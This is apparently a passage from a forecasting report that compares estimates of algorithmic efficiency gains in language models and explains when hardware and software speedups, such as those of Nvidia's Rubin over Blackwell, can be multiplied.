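A tenfold longer context is also unlikely to be ten times as useful. Tan and colleagues note that a longer context contains more irrelevant text that a model can confuse with relevant text, and can weaken the model's recall of distant text. Longer contexts can also raise total spending on computation, even though attention has become far cheaper. A developer who fills a million-token context at the old cost per token pays for about eight times as many tokens per session as before.

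## Estimating the gain from algorithms as a whole

Sparse attention is one of many changes that researchers have made to language models in the past decade, and nobody can estimate the gain from every change separately. Forecasters therefore usually estimate how much less compute a developer needs each year to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Published estimates range from 1.6 to 60 times less.

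Researchers estimate the total gain from algorithms in two ways. Some collect published models, note each one's training compute, release date and performance, and fit a trend. The trend includes everything that changed over the period, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Others run ablations, in which they take a modern training recipe, put one old component back and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same performance. Ablations identify the cause of a gain but miss changes that nobody tested, and most researchers can afford to run them only on small models.

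### Trends in published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) provided the usual starting point in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each gives a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, on standard texts from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank. They started from a known scaling law:

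loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. To represent progress, they assumed that parameters and tokens both become more effective at constant yearly rates. If each became 1.6 times as effective per year, effective compute, which is proportional to N × D, would grow by a factor of 1.6 × 1.6, or about 2.6, each year.

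In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar halving time for image recognition of 9 months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months.

The interval for language models widened between versions of the paper by Ho and colleagues. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The NeurIPS conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year. Over three years, the low end compounds to a factor of 3 and the high end to 260,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes roughly 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study.

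Parker Whitfill has criticised the statistical method for assuming that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. In fact these differ between developers, and the differences may correlate with the size of their training runs. If the developers with the largest runs also have the best algorithms and data, the fit attributes part of the gain from these to compute, and the estimate for algorithms is too low. If developers with small budgets have the most efficient methods, the estimate is too high. Anson Ho, the first author, concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection may be devastating. The true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than he and his colleagues estimated, which would be a factor of 1.1 a year.

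*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) avoids part of this problem by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency in a fit to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. By its estimate, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft 60 times as much. After allowing for these differences, the paper finds that progress shared across developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.4 per year.

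Their correction is incomplete, because it gives each developer a single level for the whole period. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile still use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. But the result makes a true rate as low as 1.1 a year look unlikely for recent models.

### Higher estimates from benchmarks

A model's loss on old Wikipedia articles is weak evidence of whether it can write software or solve a physics problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead. Models soon score near the maximum on any single benchmark, so the paper combines 38 of them. It assigns each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, chosen so that the difference between the two predicts the model's score. This puts 179 models on one scale, on which the compute needed for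 a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He is trying to cover all of training, including the later stages in which models learn to reason step by step. Published trends mostly miss those stages because developers disclose little about the compute they use. Ho says his guess might change from one day to the next.

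He also gives reasons to doubt it. At a factor of 10 a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and he finds it hard to see how their designs could differ by that much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this more direct comparison, he calculates a lower gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

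### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that a model already has. Frontier progress is the growth in what the largest training runs can achieve with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be much faster, because a later developer can distil an existing model instead of training a large one.

The highest published estimates concern catch-up. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3 to 60 times a year. The top of that range comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which in December 2025 estimated catch-up progress at 16 to 60 times a year. A government that limits the size of training runs needs such an estimate to judge how soon someone could train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster. The estimate does not apply to the largest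 runs, so a forecaster would be wrong to multiply their compute by 60 each year.

Mertens and colleagues show how far the two can diverge. They looked for the smallest model that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after correcting for lucky guesses. The compute it needed fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Even spread over the full two and a half years of data, those are factors of 4.8 and 36 a year. At the frontier, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, and compute explained 80 to 90% of performance.

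Records set by the smallest model also exaggerate typical progress. A single small model that happens to do well on one test sets the record, even if its developer can't repeat the gain in a larger model or on other tasks.

### What ablations can account for

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but warned that their data did not show even a 10,000-fold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations could have produced the extrapolated gain. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and put older components back one at a time.

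| Change | What the component does | Gain in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| SGD to AdamW | adjusts the parameters during training | 1.87× |
| Post-RMSNorm to pre-RMSNorm | rescales the numbers in each layer | 1.87× |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | represents the order of tokens | 1.44× |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | transforms numbers in the feed-forward step | 1.17× |
| Older to newer learning-rate schedules | changes the size of each training step | under 1.05× |

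Multiplying even these modest figures together overstates the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four old components. The separate ablations predicted that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They attribute this to modern components working well together, so that an old component lowers efficiency more in a modern model than it did alongside other old components.

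Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from earlier networks to transformers, gave a gain of a factor of 6.3. They used other gains reported in the literature, such as a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, to estimate that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. The combined gain was under 100, leaving a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

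### Gains that grow with compute

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues repeated the comparison with more compute. Before the transformer, the leading design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a transformer matched an LSTM trained with 6.3 times the compute, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP the ratio was 26. The transformer's advantage grows because its loss falls faster as compute increases.

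They found no such effect for the components in the table. As compute increased, the retro and modern transformers improved at nearly the same rate as each other, and so did transformers trained with SGD and those trained with AdamW.

Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with their model Chinchilla that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens for the same compute. The two rules do about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP, and the gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule grows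 in larger runs.

In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23 times a year. Scale-dependent changes made up 89% of it on a logarithmic scale. A revised version lowers the total to 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352 and Chinchilla's rule a factor of 3.7, together making up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold gain starts in 2014 rather than 2012, so the unexplained part is larger than a comparison of the two totals suggests.

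The gain from the same switch appears much smaller in the trend fitted to published models. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth a factor of 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 6.6 at 10²² FLOP. Their formula lowers the loss by a fixed proportion for every transformer, so it can capture little of an advantage that grows with compute. The fit probably assigned much of that growing advantage to the general yearly trend.

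Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the gain from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute, using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. If compute grows as it did at the frontier, the gain is 21,400-fold, or 3.5-fold per year. If compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, or 1.9-fold per year, and nearly all of it comes from the one-time switch to transformers.

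A yearly rate therefore depends on which old method serves as the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year and never changes the algorithm. The measured efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to a dense transformer it stays at a factor of 2, so the growth rate is zero.

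### From the exponent to a yearly rate

If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is proportional to compute raised to some power k, the two measurements determine k:

k = ln(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ ln(3 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵) = 1.42 ÷ 3.40 = 0.42

This estimate comes from two points, and Gundlach and colleagues don't report it as a result. But the curves they fitted to all their runs give nearly the same answer. In those fits, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so k is 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1, or 0.39.

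If training compute grows by a factor g each year, the measured gain in efficiency is g to the power k:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Measured yearly gain, k = 0.42 | Measured yearly gain, k = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| 4× | 1.8× | 1.7× |
| 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| None | 1.0× | 1.0× |

Training compute for the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, measured efficiency doubles every year even if researchers discover nothing new. If spending stayed constant and compute grew only with price-performance, by a factor of 1.5 a year, measured efficiency would grow by a factor of only 1.2 a year.

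This makes it risky to extrapolate a historical rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that compute doubled every six months over their period, or grew fourfold a year. With k = 0.42, that growth accounts for a factor of 1.8 out of their 2.7 a year, leaving a factor of 1.5 for everything else. If compute growth slowed to 1.5 times a year and everything else continued at the same rate, the measured rate would fall from 2.7 to 1.8. The calculation is rough, because many of the models in their data were well below the frontier.

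Even 1.8 a year is too high for a developer who already trains transformers. That developer gains nothing from transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs, because they wouldn't have trained an LSTM anyway. Their gain over today's methods is only a factor of 1.5 a year, which compounds to 3.4 over three years, while 2.7 a year would compound to 20.

Slower growth in compute might also reduce the 1.5. Forethought argues that larger training runs make scale-dependent innovations easier to find, because a method that is 100 times better stands out even when researchers implement it badly. The gain from mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues treated as a constant factor of 2, may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two later studies, one that estimated a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimated 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute.

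### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters and about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. They then extended the curves to around 10²³ FLOP, where no one has trained an LSTM. Extending the curves that far magnifies small errors in the exponent. From 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2,200 if the exponent is 0.42, but about 1,300 if it is 0.39.

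Gundlach and colleagues tested this by raising and lowering the difference between the two fitted exponents by 25%, while holding the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Their total, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case. The finding that a few innovations account for most of the gain is therefore more reliable than the estimate of its size.

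The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning. Researchers long believed that SGD was a poor way to train transformers, until others found settings with which it nearly matched Adam. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have made no comparable effort for LSTMs. The experiments may also understate the transformer's advantage, because they used sequences of only 128 tokens and that advantage tends to be larger on long texts.

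Other experiments give mixed support. Droppo and Elibol's 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Bansal and colleagues compared several designs in 2022, including one that combined LSTM and transformer parts, and found little difference in how they improved with more data.

Scale dependence also can't explain all recent progress. Anson Ho observes that models improved in the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

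### Better data and distillation

Forecasters usually split AI progress into compute and everything else, which they call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that this name is misleading because much of the remainder comes from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, add text written by other models, and choose material close to the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data, which would be hard to explain if the data contributed little.

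The most direct test is *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026. The researchers chose one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered with a trained classifier.

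At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 (1.51 a year), and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year). Changing both the recipe and the data from 2019 to 2025 versions reduced it by a factor of about 15 (1.57 a year), which is only about a third of the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

The experiment probably overstates the role of data at the frontier. A large model can absorb more poor text than a small one, which has little capacity to spare. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to repeat the same material many times. Forethought cites one paper arguing that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. But recipes may matter more at the frontier, because many innovations keep very large training runs stable and are not needed in small ones. The researchers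 also did not test synthetic data.

A rougher check comes from nanochat, a project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a drop of about 600 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this drop might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that uses the hardware better, and 8 from data. This division is a guess, since only the total is measured. But the factors for algorithms and data together come to 1.7 a year, close to the 1.57 in the experiment.

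Distillation can save much more compute. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT's performance with only 3% of its training compute. That cuts training compute more than 30-fold in a single step, but only for a developer catching up, since someone had to train BERT first. Distillation can't fully explain the fast progress, because some of the studies Ho reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid gains.

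Better data and scale-dependent algorithms are compatible explanations. Better data probably matters more for estimates based on benchmarks, and scale-dependent algorithms for estimates based on loss. Training on textbook-style questions and answers does little to lower the loss on a fixed set of web text, which is what Gundlach and colleagues measured, but it directly improves benchmark scores. This may be one reason why estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher than the factor of 2.7 a year that Ho and colleagues found for loss.

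The balance may be shifting back towards algorithms. Millidge noted in 2025 that developers had begun to make larger architectural changes, such as the compressed attention in DeepSeek's models, and to adopt a new training method called Muon. Reinforcement learning had also started to work well on language models, though he attributed part of that to better data, since a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn this way.

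### Choosing a figure

| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | ten easy benchmarks, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | loss, known innovations only | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | not given per year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss, published models | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.5–64 |
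| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress | 2022–2025 | about 3.4 | not given per year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | to 2025 | about 6 | 1–50 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | judgment, all of training | recent | 10 | 2–50 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | catch-up | to 2025 | 16–60 | |

A reasonable central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 3 a year, if this includes gains from better data and if compute keeps growing quickly. It lies between the estimates from the fit to loss and the fit that allows for differences between developers. Estimates from falling prices are also near 3, but they concern inference.

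A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow sharply should use a rate closer to 1.5 to 2 a year, because part of the historical rate came from larger training runs. The case for 10 rests mostly on gains made late in training, such as those from reasoning models, and developers have published little data on them. Over three years, the choice between 1.5 and 10 changes a forecast by a factor of about 300, far more than any plausible disagreement about transistors.

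## Deciding which gains may be multiplied

Two gains can be multiplied only if they count different improvements, act on the same limiting resource, cover the same share of the work and don't change each other's size. Each of these conditions fails for some pair of the gains estimated so far, and multiplying such a pair often gives a result that is wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Counting one improvement twice

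To run a model in a 4-bit format, a developer needs a chip with 4-bit arithmetic and a quantization method that keeps the rounded model accurate. A chipmaker counts the speedup as a hardware gain, and a quantization researcher may count it as an algorithmic one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests and models AI chips, puts Rubin's dense speed at about 3.5 times that of the Blackwell GB200 in both FP8 and 4-bit formats. A developer who moves from FP8 on Blackwell to NVFP4 on Rubin therefore goes from a dense peak of 5 petaflops to 35, a factor of 7 that already includes a factor of 2 for the shorter format. If a forecaster lists another factor of 2 for quantization under algorithms, the product becomes 14, twice the increase in peak speed.

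Even the single factor of 2 is too high if the 4-bit model is worse. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that, on the language model GLM-5.2, Nvidia's chips deliver more tokens per dollar in NVFP4 than Google's TPU v7 does in FP8, but with some loss of quality. An estimate of progress at a fixed level of performance should leave out any part of the speedup that comes from accepting lower accuracy.

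The overlap is larger when a forecaster multiplies one algorithmic gain by a total for all algorithms. If the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls 27-fold in three years. Multiplying this by 1.45, the gain from sparse attention in the mixed workload described earlier, gives 39. But the forecaster got 27 by assuming that researchers will keep finding improvements at the historical rate, and sparse attention is one of the improvements that would sustain that rate.

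An exception is work that the total barely covers. Trends in training compute come mostly from short texts, so they include little of the compute that sparse attention saves when a model generates text at the end of a long context. That gain belongs in a separate product for inference, where it replaces part of the algorithmic term.

### Peak speeds that no model reaches

Structured sparsity has doubled the headline speed of Nvidia's chips since the A100. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that nobody used it on model parameters, because developers first had to prune and retrain the model. Under Amdahl's law, a feature that doubles the speed of a tenth of the work gives an overall gain of 1.05, while one that applies to none of the work gives a gain of 1, meaning no speedup, regardless of the specified speed.

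The doubling cancels out when both chips' figures include it. It causes errors when a sparse speed for the new chip is compared with a dense speed for the old one, as in Nvidia's claim that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell. Rubin's sparsity for activations may prove more useful, but the early Rubin measurements that Ibarra and colleagues examined don't appear to use it.

### The roofline model

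Each step of a computation needs arithmetic and also needs data from memory. A chip can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the running time:

time = the larger of (FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson named this the roofline model in 2009. On a graph, the speed a chip can reach rises with FLOP per byte and then levels off at the chip's peak, forming the outline of a roof. A Blackwell chip with 10 petaflops of dense 4-bit arithmetic and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth reaches its peak only in steps that do at least 1,250 FLOP per byte moved. Rubin, at 35 petaflops and 22 terabytes per second, needs about 1,590.

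Text generation for a single user falls far short of this. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 56 gigabytes in NVFP4, and Rubin needs 2.6 milliseconds to read them. The 200 billion FLOP for one token take 6 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users in one batch keeps these units busier, because the chip reads the parameters once for everyone. If we ignore the key-value caches, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 450 users on Rubin and 350 on Blackwell. When a model reads a prompt, it processes thousands of tokens in one pass, so arithmetic is usually the limit even for one user.

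A forecaster might see that Rubin offers 5 times the arithmetic and 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell and multiply the two to get 14. No job gains that much from these two improvements. A step that memory limits on both chips gains 2.8, and a step that arithmetic limits on both gains 5. If a job spent half its time on Blackwell in each kind of step, the gain is

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 5 + 0.5 ÷ 2.8) = 3.6

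The bandwidth gain is better supported than the arithmetic gain. *Vera Rubin NVL72*, a technical blog post (chuanli11, 2026), takes a 2.74-fold bandwidth gain over the GB300 from the specifications, but lists the arithmetic gain as 1.6- to 5-fold and labels it an Nvidia claim. With the 3.5-fold dense arithmetic gain over the GB200, the half-and-half job runs 3.1 times as fast. In FP16, where Rubin's arithmetic is only 1.6 times as fast, the job runs 2.0 times as fast.

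Some customers have reported larger gains. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, was the first to run production work on Rubin at the cloud provider CoreWeave. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026), Rubin delivered up to 4.8 times the total token throughput of the GB200 when running a model, and 3.8 times per GPU in reinforcement learning. No mixture of 3.5 and 2.8 gives 4.8. Rubin's larger memory probably explains part of the difference. It has 288 gigabytes against the GB200's 192, so it can fit more users into a batch. A two-line roofline leaves out memory capacity and the links between chips.

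### When one gain changes another

Suppose sparse attention cuts the memory traffic in the half-and-half job to a tenth. On Blackwell this gives a gain of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. Moving the original job to Rubin gives 3.6, so the product is 6.5. But the two changes together give

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 5 + 0.05 ÷ 2.8) = 8.5

The joint gain is larger because most of the remaining work is arithmetic, which Rubin speeds up most. If the algorithm instead cut the arithmetic to a tenth, for example by reusing the stored keys and values of a repeated prompt, the joint gain would be only 5.3. An estimator can express the difference as an interaction factor:

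interaction factor = joint gain ÷ (first gain × second gain)

The ratio is 1.3 in the sparse attention case and 0.8 in the other. Measuring it takes four runs, with the old and new algorithms each run on the old and new chips, and few publications report all four. The same ratio can also be calculated for algorithmic changes. It was 0.4 for the modern components in the small transformers described earlier, and 0.3 for better data and better training recipes.

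Chip designers try to raise the factor by building for algorithms that developers already use, an approach called co-design. Ibarra and colleagues list several examples in Rubin. It computes twice as many 16-bit exponentials per clock cycle, which softmax needs, so softmax delays the matrix multiplications in attention less. It can also switch between the experts of a mixture-of-experts model without rewriting a descriptor in memory each time.

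Rubin can also store each parameter as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, with a separate table for every block of 512 parameters. A quantization algorithm chooses the eight values to fit the block. Including the tables, each parameter takes 3.125 bits. For Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this reduces storage from about 1,490 gigabytes in the 4-bit format MXFP4 to 1,094, a factor of 1.36. However, the chip looks up the values and then multiplies them in FP8, at half its NVFP4 speed. The factor of 1.36 therefore helps when reading parameters from memory limits the chip's speed. Forecasters can't multiply it by Rubin's full gain in 4-bit arithmetic, because the chip can't use both modes for the same multiplication.

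A change in software can also make a new kind of chip worth building. Many operators now use disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips reads prompts and another generates tokens. In 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for reading prompts. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes it as a single-die chip with very high arithmetic throughput relative to its memory bandwidth. Such a chip would spend much of its time waiting for data from memory if it also generated tokens. Its advantage therefore depends on the serving method, so an estimate should use a single term for the combined gain from the chip and the serving method.

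Extra memory can have a similar effect. The GB300 has 1.5 times as much memory as the GB200, but SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times the throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The extra memory allowed the model to be divided among chips in a way that wouldn't fit in the GB200's memory. Faster 4-bit arithmetic may also explain part of the gain.

However, co-design doesn't always tie a model to one kind of chip. Shan and colleagues found that Google's TPU v7 could run Meta's Muse Spark Open at a competitive cost, even though Meta had designed the model's architecture for GPUs.

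### Utilisation, cost and power

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload reaches. The useful gain from a new chip is

gain in peak speed × (utilisation of the new chip ÷ utilisation of the old chip)

New chips usually have lower utilisation at first, because engineers have had less time to tune software for them. Arithmetic is the main limit in training, and Rubin's peak dense 4-bit throughput is about 2.3 times that of the GB300. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. If the best result used 4-bit arithmetic throughout, Rubin's utilisation was about 86% of the GB300's.

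For inference, software matters much more. SemiAnalysis measured a B300 chip running DeepSeek R1 at about 1,000 tokens per second with plain serving. Disaggregated serving and spreading the model's experts over many chips raised the speed per chip to about 8,000. Adding multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens at once, raised it to about 14,000. Comparing a tuned new chip with an untuned old one could therefore show a 14-fold gain even if the chips were identical. After the release of DeepSeek V4, SemiAnalysis recorded a hundredfold improvement in 26 days, which reflects how poorly the first software ran the model more than any rate of progress.

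Epoch AI has tried to separate the hardware from the software by modelling how many agent requests a chip could serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. Rubin scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on the resulting index, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). When Epoch AI checked the model against Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted throughput. The gain of 2.2 still holds if Rubin also reaches half of its prediction, but it falls to 1.8 if Rubin's newer software gets it to only 40%.

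Rubin's gain per dollar is smaller than its gain per chip, because each chip costs more. Ibarra and colleagues put the total cost of owning and running a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour, about 1.5 times the $2.36 for a GB300. Dividing a 2.2-fold gain per chip by that ratio gives a gain of about 1.5-fold per dollar.

Power limits also reduce gains that look independent. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, says the company's power management can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. If it does this by giving each chip less power, the chips run slower. With 40% more chips, each gets 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%, of its former power. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, power falls with the cube of the speed, so each chip runs at 89% of its former speed and the total gain is 1.4 × 0.89, or 1.25. Work that is waiting for memory would slow less, and operators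 may also find power that was reserved for their chips but never used.

Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* presents several such gains as compounding. Nvidia claims up to 10 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell, a fall in total facility power from 1.25 to 1.1 times the power used by the computers, and up to 30% more GPUs within the same power limit. Multiplying these would give 10 × 1.14 × 1.3, or almost 15, but that may count some of the cooling twice, because Nvidia lists "full-rack thermals" among the sources of the tenfold gain. The 30% has the same problem as the 40%.

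### Why Rubin's reported gains range from 1.4 to 67

Nvidia also claims that Rubin cuts the cost of a token to about a tenth of Blackwell's on the model Kimi K2. Koparkar reports that on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Rubin has up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 and up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia made those measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them. According to Asianet Newsable, SemiAnalysis modeled a much smaller advantage of 39% more revenue and 42% more profit per gigawatt than the strongest GB300 configuration. But the same report says that SemiAnalysis found up to 67 times the throughput for the same total cost when each user receives 170 tokens per second.

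The 30, the 39% and the 67 all come from AgentX, an open benchmark built on recorded coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). The figures differ so much mainly because of the operating point, which is the combination of batch size and speed per user at which two systems are compared.

The 100-billion-parameter model from the roofline example shows how this works. Suppose each user's cache takes up 0.5 gigabytes and memory bandwidth is the only limit on speed. To produce one token for everyone in the batch, the chip has to read the parameters once and every user's cache once. The number of users it can serve at a given speed is

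users = (bandwidth ÷ speed per user − size of the parameters) ÷ cache per user

Both chips in the table have 288 gigabytes of memory, enough for the parameters and about 460 users. Blackwell reads 8 terabytes per second and Rubin reads 22.

| Minimum speed per user | Blackwell, total tokens per second | Rubin, total tokens per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens per second | 12,900 | 35,400 | 2.8 |
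| 50 | 10,400 | 35,400 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 4,800 | 32,800 | 6.9 |
| 120 | 2,500 | 30,500 | 12 |
| 135 | 810 | 28,800 | 35 |
| 150 | impossible | 27,100 | none |

Rubin's bandwidth is 2.8 times Blackwell's in every row. At 135 tokens per second, Blackwell spends nearly all its time reading the parameters and can serve only six users, while Rubin can serve 213. Above 142 tokens per second, Blackwell can't serve any. Real systems reach higher speeds by splitting a model across many chips, but the ratio of users served still grows without limit as the older system approaches its maximum speed.

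Ibarra and colleagues found the same pattern in measured data. They compared CoreWeave's results for Rubin on DeepSeek R1, which they hadn't verified, with their own July 2026 results for the GB300. Rubin's advantage per megawatt was about 2x up to 100 tokens per second per user and about 4x near 200. It was 5.4x at 300, but the GB300 could barely run at that speed.

CoreWeave had advertised a tenfold gain from the same Rubin measurements. That figure holds at about 150 tokens per second and compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software, so it includes a year of software progress on the older system. CoreWeave notes that the GB200's early results improved substantially with tuning and expects the same for Rubin, so the measured advantage over the GB300 could still grow.

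Nvidia (2026) stated the operating points in the MLPerf results it published in November. Both systems ran Kimi K3 and had to give each user at least 50 tokens per second, averaged over the whole request.

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous queries | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
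| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Rubin's advantage is 11-fold per kilowatt and 28-fold per chip. The GB300 system was handling only one query per chip, which suggests it was close to its maximum speed on this model. When the two systems handle the same number of queries, Nvidia says Rubin is 3 to 5 times as fast per user across the three models it tested. The Rubin results were provisional because MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, had not yet verified them.

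| Source | Older system and workload | Speed per user | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asianet Newsable, on SemiAnalysis | strongest GB300 setup, AgentX | not fixed | 1.39 in revenue per gigawatt |
| Ibarra and colleagues | GB300, DeepSeek R1 | up to 100 | about 2 per megawatt |
| Ibarra and colleagues | GB300, DeepSeek R1 | 300 | 5.4 per megawatt |
| Ibarra and colleagues | GB200 with 2025 software, DeepSeek R1 | 150 | about 10 per megawatt |
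| Nvidia | GB300, Kimi K3 | at least 50 | 11 per kilowatt |
| Nvidia | GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX | 160 | up to 30 per megawatt |
| Asianet Newsable, on SemiAnalysis | GB300, AgentX | 170 | up to 67 per dollar of total cost |

The lowest figure is for the GB300's strongest setup, presumably at a speed that suits it, while the highest is for a speed at which the GB300 produces very little. Revenue also depends on what customers pay for faster tokens, so 1.39 doesn't measure throughput alone.

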